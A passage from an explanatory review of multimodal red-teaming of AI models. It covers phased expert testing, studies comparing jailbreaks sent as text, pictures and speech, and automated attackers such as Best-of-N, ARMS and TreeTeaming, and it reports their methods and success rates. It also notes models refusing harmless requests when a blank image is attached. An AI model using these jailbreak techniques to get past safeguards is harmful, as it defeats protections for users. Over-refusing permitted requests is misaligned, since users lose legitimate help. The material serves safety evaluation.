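| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | With early safeguards | One or more exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | With improved safeguards | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Final candidates | Several exchanges in real time |

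The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part more than once. OpenAI does not explain the size of each group, but ten people can find obvious faults in an early model before the company spends time and money on a larger group. Adding images only in the second phase also makes it easier to tell whether a fault comes from the image input.

In the first three phases, testers used an internal tool. In the fourth, they used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, because OpenAI wanted them to have the same experience as real users. They could interrupt the model while it was talking, which OpenAI had seen weaken GPT-4o's safeguards. The third phase was still needed because the fourth did not cover typed input or image generation.

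Besides looking for forbidden instructions, testers checked whether GPT-4o would identify people, guess at private traits, help with impersonation or encourage users to treat it as human. They also examined its scientific abilities and its behaviour in different languages. When OpenAI published its report in August, outside testers were still working on the version that other companies could build into their own products.

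### "Security theater" and what companies disclose

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that red teaming, as companies and governments publicly define it, is security theatre when treated as a remedy for every possible risk. They did not call the exercises useless, and in all six cases they reviewed, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

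The researchers mainly complain that the term "red-teaming" covers very different activities. An exercise may last half an hour or six months, and its testers may be doctors, members of the public or other AI models. A company can therefore say that it red-teamed a model without revealing much about how good the testing was. Developers also gave few details about how they had dealt with the problems found, so it was often hard to tell whether they had solved them. The researchers relied on public documents and recognised that companies may do more in private.

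Feffer and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These cover the version of the model, the threat model, the choice of testers, their resources, and who is responsible for fixing what they find. OpenAI answers several of them in its account of GPT-4o, including which versions people tested and with what inputs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. Domain experts can help widen that focus if the developer lets them question a product's purpose as well as its answers.

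Some recent documents report scores for image inputs but say little about who carried out the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. The section on images does not say who wrote the requests or whether experts judged the answers. The card does mention difficult requests from human red teaming, and both internal and external testing for jailbreaks.

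Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, states that the safety results it lists come from automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming". People may still have tested the model, since Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says that the company also red-teams its models and products. Google DeepMind publishes separate cards for its audio models, including one for Gemini 3.8 Audio in September 2026.

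The inputs that need testing differ between companies. Anthropic lists text and images as the inputs for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and counts voice dictation as text. Testers of a model used this way need to check what happens when dictation software mishears a word, but the speaker's tone matters much less than it did for GPT-4o.

### How instructions affect what testers find

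In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues examined how much the results of an exercise depend on its instructions. They first reviewed 228 exercises and testing methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some told testers only to make the model behave badly, while others defined each type of harm and gave complete examples of attacks.

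The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models in place of human testers. They took instructions from five real exercises with people and rewrote each set three times, to ask about physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy. For each type of harm, they wrote a broad version, an intermediate version and one that named a specific harm, which gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 text prompts from each set and refined them against five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 results were usable.

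| Feature of the instructions | Versions compared | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the harm | Broad / intermediate / specific | 18.3 / 16.1 / 17.3 |
| Length | Short / medium / long | 18.0 / 14.9 / 19.2 |
| Examples | Without / with | 14.4 / 21.7 |
| Definitions of harm | Without / with | 18.7 / 15.1 |

For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, but for the other two subjects, success fell as the instructions became more specific. The largest model tested, GLM-5.2, gave harmful replies to 13.9% of attacks based on a broad instruction about physical harm, but to only 5.3% when the instruction named a particular poison. The researchers suggest that the specific request triggered the model's refusals. A broad instruction also lets an attacker choose easier targets, so its higher success rate does not make it a better way to investigate the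 poison.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers did not add or remove these features. They compared the five original sets of instructions, some of which already had them. The sets also differed in other ways, and with only five to compare, those differences could explain part of the effect.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions affect the results nearly as much as the choice of model. In their analysis, a typical change of model altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change of subject by about 1.24. But changing the subject means asking about a different harm, not just changing the wording. Wording did make a measurable difference, but the features in the table and the differences between models, subjects and original instructions together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

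A stronger AI attacker produced the same main patterns, as did attacks on a leading commercial model. But the study used no human testers, images or sound, so it cannot show how a doctor would respond to different instructions. An experienced doctor might depend less on examples than an AI attacker does, or might copy them and overlook other problems. Developers who run expert exercises should still publish the instructions, or at least describe their main features, because finding few problems in an area may mean only that the instructions directed testers elsewhere.

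### An illustrative exercise for a medical voice assistant

In a hypothetical exercise, a hospital wants to use an assistant that looks at chest X-rays and answers doctors' spoken questions. It first wants to know whether the assistant ever reports a problem on the wrong side of the body. The main threat model is an honest mistake by a doctor or technician, and the second is a third party who tampers with an image before it reaches the assistant.

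The team has six radiologists, three emergency doctors who would use the assistant at work, and three attack specialists. The emergency doctors have different accents and are used to speaking in a noisy ward. Everyone uses the finished application on the hospital's own equipment, because a problem could come from the microphone or the way the application displays an image.

The exercise begins with open exploration. Only half the team receives examples of earlier failures, in case the examples narrow the search. The attack specialists try altered images and hidden text, while the doctors ask the questions they would ask about real patients. Exploration ends after two sessions in a row without a new kind of serious error, or after ten sessions in total.

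The team then measures one risk in detail, using 300 X-rays from different patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each X-ray shows a problem in one lung and carries a letter marking the left or right side of the body. The team makes a copy of each with the wrong letter. A doctor records three questions about every X-ray, one that names the correct side, one that names the wrong side and one that doesn't mention a side. This gives six combinations, and the assistant should respond to them as follows.

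| Spoken question | X-ray with the correct letter | X-ray with the wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| Names no side | Report the correct side | Report the correct side and question the letter |
| Names the correct side | Confirm it | Confirm it and question the letter |
| Names the wrong side | Correct the doctor | Correct the doctor and question the letter |

The combination at the bottom right is the hardest because the doctor's question and the letter are wrong in the same way. The assistant has to detect the error from the position of the heart, which is normally mostly on the left. Testing each mistake separately would not show what happens when they reinforce each other.

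Two radiologists listen to each reply and score it independently. They give 0 for a correct reply, 1 for a minor error, 2 for an error that could delay treatment and 3 for an error that could cause serious harm. They also record whether the assistant pointed out the conflict. A third radiologist settles any disagreement. At two minutes a reply, the first two radiologists would need 120 hours between them to score all 1,800 conversations, so expert testing is expensive.

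The number of X-rays needed depends on how rare an error the hospital wants to detect. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the assistant makes no serious errors on 300 X-rays in one combination, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate for that combination is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 X-rays, also without a serious error. Both limits apply only to patients, voices and equipment like those in the test.

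The team completes this stage even if early results look good, because stopping early would make the assistant seem safer than the evidence supports. If the assistant makes one serious error, it misses the 1% target and the hospital postpones the launch, but the team still completes the set to estimate how common the error is. After the developer makes changes, the radiologists repeat the test with new X-rays. The hospital writes down the target and this rule before testing begins so that the developer cannot relax them after seeing the results.

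## The same requests compared as text, picture and speech, 2024 to 2026

To find out whether pictures or sound make a model less safe, testers need matched requests, which ask for the same thing in each form. Without them, testers can't tell whether a picture or recording that gets a forbidden answer would also have worked as text. Suppose 10 of 100 typed requests for insults succeed, and 40 of 100 pictures asking about weapons succeed. The pictures may explain the difference, or the model may be worse at refusing questions about weapons.

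*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) applies this idea on a large scale. It turns each of 972 requests into 24 combinations of text, images, audio and video, and scores how consistently a model behaves across them. Even when requests are perfectly matched, the results can mislead if a model gives a harmless answer only because it misunderstood the picture or recording. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) counts such replies separately as "safe by accident". They made up 9.9% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight models tested.

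### Plain requests read aloud

In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same safety tests as text and as synthetic speech. The share of safe replies was 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech. The model's scores for answering harmless requests were only two percentage points apart, so it did not achieve this by refusing more of everything. In six more serious categories, the largest gap was three points, for non-violent crime, where speech scored better. OpenAI concluded that training the model to refuse in text had also worked for audio.

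This is good evidence about plain requests in a clean synthetic voice, but not about the noise, echoes and interruptions that seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards. The model also handled nearly all the typed requests safely, so harder requests might have revealed a gap between text and speech.

Wang and colleagues found much the same on other models. They tested requests as text, clean speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds, in English and Chinese. The models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech. The gap was much larger when the voice made a request risky, as with the child asking about a power drill. But leading models usually responded appropriately when a written note mentioned the child.

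Both studies relied mainly on synthetic speech, whereas Savoldi and colleagues recruited 52 researchers to record harmful and stereotyped requests in their own voices. In the open models, unsafe replies became more common when a typed request came with an irrelevant recording, such as silence or background noise. They seemed to become more common still when a person spoke the harmful part aloud. The three closed models gave unsafe replies to at most 3.1% of requests overall, compared with 21.9% for Mistral AI's Voxtral.

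The effect of using speech instead of text can differ between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio than to text, while Alibaba's Qwen2 did the opposite. Both differences were small.

### Requests written as pictures in seven languages

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) made a similar comparison for pictures. They took harmful English requests from a public collection and machine-translated them into six other languages. They sent each request either as typed text or as a picture of the same words in black on white, with no accompanying text. They tested three models on three samples of 140 requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the average percentage of requests that produced a harmful reply, first as typed text and then as a picture.

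| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 / 5 | 11 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Spanish | 1 / 10 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| French | 1 / 13 | 4 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
| German | 2 / 19 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 7 |
| Czech | 1 / 15 | 4 / 19 | 2 / 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 / 21 | 5 / 22 | 9 / 29 |
| Valencian | 1 / 32 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 16 |

Derner and Batistič conclude that sending requests as pictures substantially increases their success rate. This is true of Czech and Slovenian on all three models, but not of English. Averaged over the models, the success rate went from about 5% for typed requests to 4% for pictures in English, and from 5% to 24% in Slovenian.

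The weakness appeared when requests combined an uncommon language with a picture, perhaps because developers' safety training includes few examples of that combination. Language alone cannot explain the result, since typed requests in Slovenian mostly failed too. The researchers checked only some of the translations, but the typed and picture versions used the same translations, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

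### Altered pictures and altered speech

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects in *Beyond Text*. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Their 1,900 prompts appear to be 190 requests in ten forms: one typed, three that put some or all of the request in a picture, and six spoken, five of them with altered sound. They tested four vision-language models and three audio-language models, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies.

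The largest increases were on the 100 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Typed requests rarely succeeded, but splitting the key words across pictures succeeded up to 89% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 models. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the highest rates were between 17% and 24%. These figures contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that this method exceeded 70% on all models.

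Requests on the same subjects succeeded 25% of the time in plain synthetic speech on GPT-4o's audio version, and adding an echo raised this to 74%. For general harmful requests, most alterations to the speech succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues also contrast a 0% success rate for GPT-4o in text with 74% in audio. The figures come from different versions of GPT-4o, and the researchers give no results for typed requests to the audio version, so the comparison is not matched. They also left out types of test item that had worked poorly on the models they were testing, which probably made the picture attacks look stronger than they would on a neutral set of requests.

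### Adding a picture with nothing in it

An attached picture can affect refusals even if it is blank. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky, with and without a plain white image. They ran five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The blank image made refusals clearly more likely in 10 settings and clearly less likely in 7.

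The researchers separated a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If *H* is the share of harmful requests it refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, they calculate

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) and *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower *c* means the model refuses more overall, and a higher *d*′ means it distinguishes better between the two kinds of request.

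Without an image, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%. Its *c* therefore fell from about −0.52 to −1.25, while *d*′ fell from 1.54 to 1.21. In a test with only harmful requests, the model would have looked safer, but it had mainly become more reluctant to answer anything. One version of LLaVA-1.5 instead refused fewer harmful requests with the blank image, down from 61.8% to 29.3%.

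An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Typed filler text of the same length usually had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect, so the extra length does not explain most of the change.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this disproves the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that refusal depends primarily on the text. That study combined 472 harmful aims with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed request. Ten open models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of typed harmful requests without a picture, and 6% or less of typed harmless requests. Adding a blank image to a harmful request changed the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points.

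The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, so most decisions were easy. Zhang and colleagues used harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a small change in caution can alter many decisions. The content of a request still usually matters more than whether it comes with a picture, but the picture's effect is too large for testers to ignore.

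### Appen's tests of two generations of models

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) describes the first phase of a study by Appen, a company that sells red-teaming. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 requests that combined text with a picture, and a text-only equivalent of each. The 726 prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The researchers sent them to four commercial models in 2025, and later to a successor of each.

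People rated every reply on a scale from 1, not at all harmful, to 5, extremely harmful. They did not know which model had written a reply or whether the request had included a picture. Seventeen people took part in the first phase and 12 in the second, giving 82,256 ratings in total.

The researchers concluded that text was more effective than pictures in the first phase, but that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally vulnerable to both. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

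| Developer | First model | With picture | Text only | Successor | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8 | 30 | GPT-5 | 27 | 26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Mistral AI | Pixtral 12B | 61 | 64 | Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45 | 32 | Qwen Omni | 35 | 33 |

Ford and colleagues define the success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their counts show that it is the share of individual ratings above 1. A reply that only a few people considered mildly harmful therefore still adds to it.

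#### Figures that disagree

The main text of the researchers' account of both phases gives different rates for the first four models: 6.7% with pictures and 4.3% with text for GPT-4o, below 3% with either for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and 72% with pictures for Pixtral 12B. These rates cannot be right, because they do not produce the averages of 31% with pictures and 35% with text given in the same account. They also do not fit its statement that success rose by 18 points with pictures and fell by 4 with text from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

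Appendix D of that account gives 9% and 30% for GPT-4o, which fits both statements. The rating counts that Ford and colleagues published for the first phase give almost the same result, and the table above uses them for the first four models. The abstract's conclusions about text and pictures are therefore based on the appendix figures, not those in the main text.

The appendix puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 9% overall, but its own counts give 11%, so the rise to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 8 or 9 points, not the stated 10. The main text also says that text prompts worked better on every model in the first phase, but they did much worse on Qwen VL Plus.

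The account's counts do not support its claim that the Claude models had low harm scores because of high refusal rates. Flat refusals, in which the model declined to engage at all, made up 13% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and less than 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4o.

#### What the comparison measured

The first-phase advantage for text depends on GPT-4o. The other three models averaged 38% with pictures and 37% without. GPT-4o seems to have resisted requests with pictures mainly by refusing to engage. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o flatly refused a typical request with a picture 83% of the time, compared with 40% for a typical text-only request.

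Some pairs were also not closely matched. In one, the text version named a singer, while the other version referred to the person in the picture. A model that won't identify people from photographs might refuse the second version for that reason alone.

Of the 363 requests with pictures, 211 paired harmful typed text with a harmless picture, 89 put harmful text inside the picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The study therefore mostly measured the effect of adding a harmless picture to a harmful typed request, which is closer to the blank-image experiment than to Derner and Batistič's test.

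### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks tested. OpenAI changed only the form of plain requests and found almost no difference. Kumar and colleagues also split up key words or distorted the sound, then compared these disguised requests with plain typed ones, so the disguise may account for part of the increase. Disguising or reframing typed text can help an attacker too. When Derner and Batistič added a jailbreak instruction to typed English requests, the success rate on Llama 4 Scout rose from 11% to 21%, while putting the plain request in a picture lowered it to 4%. FigStep's picture worked better than the same words typed, but the models tested were from 2023.

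Flat refusals fell from 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5, which may be why GPT-5 no longer showed a large gap between pictures and text. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 because "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14% and moderate ones rose slightly. The two most serious ratings together fell from 9.4% to 5.5%, so the higher success rate does not mean that GPT-5 was more dangerous overall. The raters also changed between the phases, which could have affected how often replies were rated mildly harmful.

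Most of these studies used only English, which can hide weaknesses in other languages. Savoldi and colleagues found unsafe replies to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The English set contained extra requests, so the comparison is only partly matched, but it suggests the problem is not confined to languages with few speakers.

How researchers score refusals can change the apparent size of an effect. GPT-4.1 mini refused 79% of the typed Slovenian requests and 54% of the pictures. If every other reply counted as a success, the success rate would roughly double, from 21% for text to 46% for pictures. Derner and Batistič scored harm separately and found a tenfold rise, from 2% to 21%. Kumar and colleagues usually counted harmful instructions as a success even if they came with a warning, and such replies made up about half the successes on Llama 4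 Scout.

Derner and Batistič, Kumar and colleagues, and Appen tested only harmful requests. Their results cannot show whether a model that resisted requests sent as pictures had recognised the harm or had become more likely to refuse any request, as Qwen3-VL-2B did when given a blank image.

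## Automated attackers, from late 2024

A human team cannot try every combination of input, edit and strategy. Testing every ordered pair of 17 attack strategies on 500 harmful requests would take 136,000 conversations. At two minutes each, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to test a single model, and the developer might have replaced it by then. Researchers had already automated attacks on text-only models, and from late 2024 they increasingly did the same for models that take images and audio. Their programs create an attack, send it to the target and have another AI model judge the reply.

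### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Qian and Li used on speech, is a black-box attack that needs no strategy. A program sends randomly edited versions of a harmful request until a judge model finds a harmful reply or the program has made N tries. For text, it changes the capitalisation and scrambles some characters, and for pictures it varies how the written request looks.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this on 159 requests, with up to 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for pictures or speech. People reviewed every reply the judge flagged and counted it as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

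| Model | Text | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71–72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

The paper gives both figures for GPT-4o's speech, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not take audio. All three models are now out of date, but the contrast with a single try is still useful. One unedited typed request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Making 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

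Both the edits and the repetition mattered. Over 500 tries, edited speech succeeded on three times as many requests to GPT-4o as the same recording played repeatedly. But the results depend on the set-up. Qian and Li found a success rate of only 13% on GPT-4o in a test that used synthetic voices instead of human ones and defined success more strictly.

#### What repeated tries add up to

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

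1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

If a model refuses 98 times out of 100 (*p* = 2%), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts (*N* = 100) has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

In practice, requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests succeed on 20% of tries and the other 90 never succeed. The average is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only about 10, not 87. Hughes and colleagues' results show a milder version of this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 41% of typed requests succeeded within 100 tries. If all the requests had been equally hard and the tries independent, 99.5% would have succeeded within 1,000 tries, but only 78% had succeeded even after 10,000.

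Tries at the same request are not always independent either. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it worked 30% of the time for text, 25% for pictures and 15% for speech. A version that has worked once is therefore unreliable, but still far more likely to work than a typical new one, so ten repeats of one version are not equivalent to ten new edits. Later tries also depend on earlier ones if the attacker learns from failures or the company blocks the account.

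Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests that succeeded, *R*, roughly followed a power law,

−log *R* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Success grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts because the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that a limited set of requests follows such a law only until its single hardest request dominates the curve. The law is useful to testers with small budgets. From the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues forecast the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

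### ARMS

Best-of-N does not use a model's refusals to choose its next attempt. An agent (a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools) can read the reply and try something different. The attack that jailbroke GPT-5 by recombining elementary strategies is an example. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR conference, describes an agent that attacks vision-language models with text and pictures.

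The tester gives the agent either a specific harmful request or just the definition of a risk, such as a form of manipulation that the EU AI Act prohibits. If given only a definition, language models write several requests and discard those that are too similar. GPT-4o, acting as the attacker, then chooses from 17 attacks. Some write the request in a picture or disguise it as an office conversation, and others build up to it over several messages. The attacker can apply a second attack to the result of the first before sending anything to the target.

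A judge, also GPT-4o by default, scores the reply. If the reply is not harmful enough, the attacker receives the score and tries again, for up to 30 turns. The agent then stores what worked in a memory grid with one cell for each pairing of a risk and an attack. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring attempt, which stops one successful trick from filling the memory. For a new request, the agent usually looks up the most similar past attempts. It ignores the memory at first, to explore widely, and later ignores it about 10% of the time. On one test against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 95% with its memory and 89% without it.

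Chen and colleagues used three public sets of harmful requests and three that they generated from the EU AI Act, a list of web security risks and a report on financial risks. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the six sets. SI-Attack shuffles pieces of the text and picture. X-Teaming uses several AI agents that work together, but it attacks only with text.

| Target | Direct request | SI-Attack | X-Teaming | ARMS |
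|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 33 | 19 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 33 | 61 | 89 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6 | 50 | 34 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 41 | 65 | 88 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13 | 76 | 67 | 95 |

The paper's headline improvement of 52.1% is the gap in percentage points between ARMS and X-Teaming on Claude 4 Sonnet. SI-Attack did better than X-Teaming on that model, so ARMS led the strongest older method by 37 points. These averages also mix two measures. On the public sets, the "success rate" is the judge's average score, while on the other three it is the share of replies that got the highest possible score.

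To check whether the agent was simply picking the right attack for each request, the researchers tried every attack on every request and kept the best result. This scored 84% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while ARMS scored 95% on the same requests. Combining and refining attacks seems to help, although the agent also had more chances to respond to failures.

Picture attacks contributed less than Chen and colleagues suggest by calling them indispensable. When the agent could use only text attacks, its scores on two of the test sets fell by 4 to 8 points on GPT-4o and by 7 to 8 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to between 73% and 89%.

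The researchers also turned the successful attacks into ARMS-Bench, a collection of 30,000 examples in 51 risk categories. They replaced each harmful reply with a refusal that explains the problem, then trained InternVL3-38B on the examples. On the EU AI Act requests, the agent that had produced the examples saw its success rate against the model fall from 88% to 29%. On one of the public sets, the agent's rate fell only from 99% to 70%, although SI-Attack, an older attack, stopped working altogether.

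### TreeTeaming

ARMS starts from 17 attacks that people supplied. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) describes a program that starts from a single example and looks for new strategies. It organises them as a tree, where each branch is a broad idea, such as imitating an authority, and each leaf is a specific way to carry it out with text and a picture.

A language model decides whether to improve an existing strategy or invent another. It tests each one on 50 requests and improves the best only if its success rate exceeds a threshold,

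*τ* = max{0.4 × (1 − *n*/15), 0.1},

where *n* is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. A strategy that works on 25% of requests would be too weak to improve when there are three strategies, because the threshold is then 32%. With nine strategies the threshold is 16%, so the same strategy would qualify. The program thus explores early and concentrates on what it has found later.

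A second language model uses image-editing tools to turn each strategy into a picture and text, and a checker rejects attempts that don't follow the strategy. On 500 requests, TreeTeaming's success rate averaged 89% across 12 models, from 62% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% on LLaVA-1.5. It had the highest rate on every model except GPT-4o, where it reached 88% and an older method reached 98%. Replacing the tree with a plain list of strategies lowered the rate on GPT-4o to 72% and made the strategies more alike.

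The strategies worked better on a new model than the attacks built from them. Attacks built for DeepSeek-VL, an open model, succeeded on only 19% of requests when Li and colleagues sent them to GPT-4o. When the program used the same strategies to build new attacks for GPT-4o, it succeeded on 82%. A tester who saves only the pictures and prompts that worked may therefore wrongly conclude that a new model lacks the weakness.

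### OpenRT

Studies of single tools usually differ in their requests, judges and targets. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a common framework that lets testers swap the target, the attack or the judge without rewriting the rest. It contains 37 published attacks, 35 of which work without access to a model's parameters. The researchers ran those 35 with the same requests, the same attacking model where one was needed, and GPT-4o mini as the judge.

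The researchers tested 20 models, but only ten faced picture attacks. The other ten faced 26 text attacks. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average success rate, at 13%, followed by those on GPT-5.2 at 23% and Gemini 3 Pro at 33%. Success rates varied widely between attacks. On GPT-5.2, FigStep succeeded on 2% of requests, while EvoSynth, in which several AI agents write and improve attack programs, succeeded on 99%. EvoSynth also reached 74% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the researchers who ran these tests had also developed EvoSynth.

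Wang and colleagues describe a critical gap between pictures and text, with visual inputs often getting past safeguards designed for text, but their own results vary by model. The nine picture attacks averaged 15% on GPT-5.2, compared with 26% for the text attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, pictures averaged 19% and text 11%, and on Gemini 3 Pro the two averages were close.

### What the success rates measure

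The tools differ in ways that make their success rates hard to compare.

| Tool | Inputs | Limit on attempts | Main judge | Newest commercial targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Text, pictures, speech | 7,200 or 10,000 tries | GPT-4o, then people | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ARMS | Text, pictures | 30 turns | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
| TreeTeaming | Text, pictures | 15 strategies, 5 refinements per test | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
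| OpenRT | Text, pictures | Depends on the attack | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

None of these targets is its developer's newest model at the end of 2026, so the high rates on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence about current models. However, testers can rerun the tools on a new model much more easily than they can repeat a human exercise. In OpenRT, which has the most recent evidence, GPT-5.2 resisted most older attacks but almost none of EvoSynth's.

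#### Errors by the judge

An automated attacker that stops when the judge reports a success will also stop when the judge reports one wrongly. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If these errors are independent, an attacker with 30 tries would record a success on 45% of requests. Hughes and colleagues avoided inflated rates by reviewing the flagged replies, but the program had already stopped at each false alarm, so it could have missed a real success later.

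*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate. The researchers ran eight text attacks on three small open models. One attack, which translated requests into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase. The rate fell to 2.7% when the judge was a Qwen3 model that also scored how specific and convincing the replies were, and the attack dropped from first place to last. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

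Better judges still make errors. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers labelled 300 conversations. GPT-4o mini scored 66% against their labels on F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms. An open model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 86%. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three people on 94% of 200 replies, and Llama Guard 3 on 91%. The two studies used different replies, instructions and measures, so a judge that does well in one setting needs checking in another. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard tends to mark harmless answers as unsafe in long text conversations.

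Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini's labels matched those of each of two people on 81% to 82% of replies, while the two people's labels matched each other on only 76%.

The judge can also affect the attack, because its scores guide the next attempt. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the success rate of ARMS against GPT-4o on the EU AI Act requests rose from 77% to 100%. They suggest that o3-mini gave better guidance. This is plausible, since the two judges gave similar overall success rates (77% and 78%) when they scored attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they disagreed on the exact score of about one reply in five.

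#### Unequal attempts

Li and colleagues gave fixed attacks such as FigStep five tries with the same input. TreeTeaming could develop 15 strategies and refine each test up to five times, which could mean 75 versions of one request. Part of its lead may therefore come from having more tries. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries, or the same total computation, since some attacks also compute a lot between tries.

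Nguyen and colleagues found that such choices can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords requests beat one that uses nested fictional scenes by 32 percentage points, but the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies from the model per request and the other only one. When both were limited to five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the rewording search worked, so the reversal was not due only to the number of replies.

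A common framework does not solve this problem. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, one attack made 9,705 calls to AI models and succeeded on 11% of requests, while several others used a small fraction of that computation.

#### Variety and sheer success

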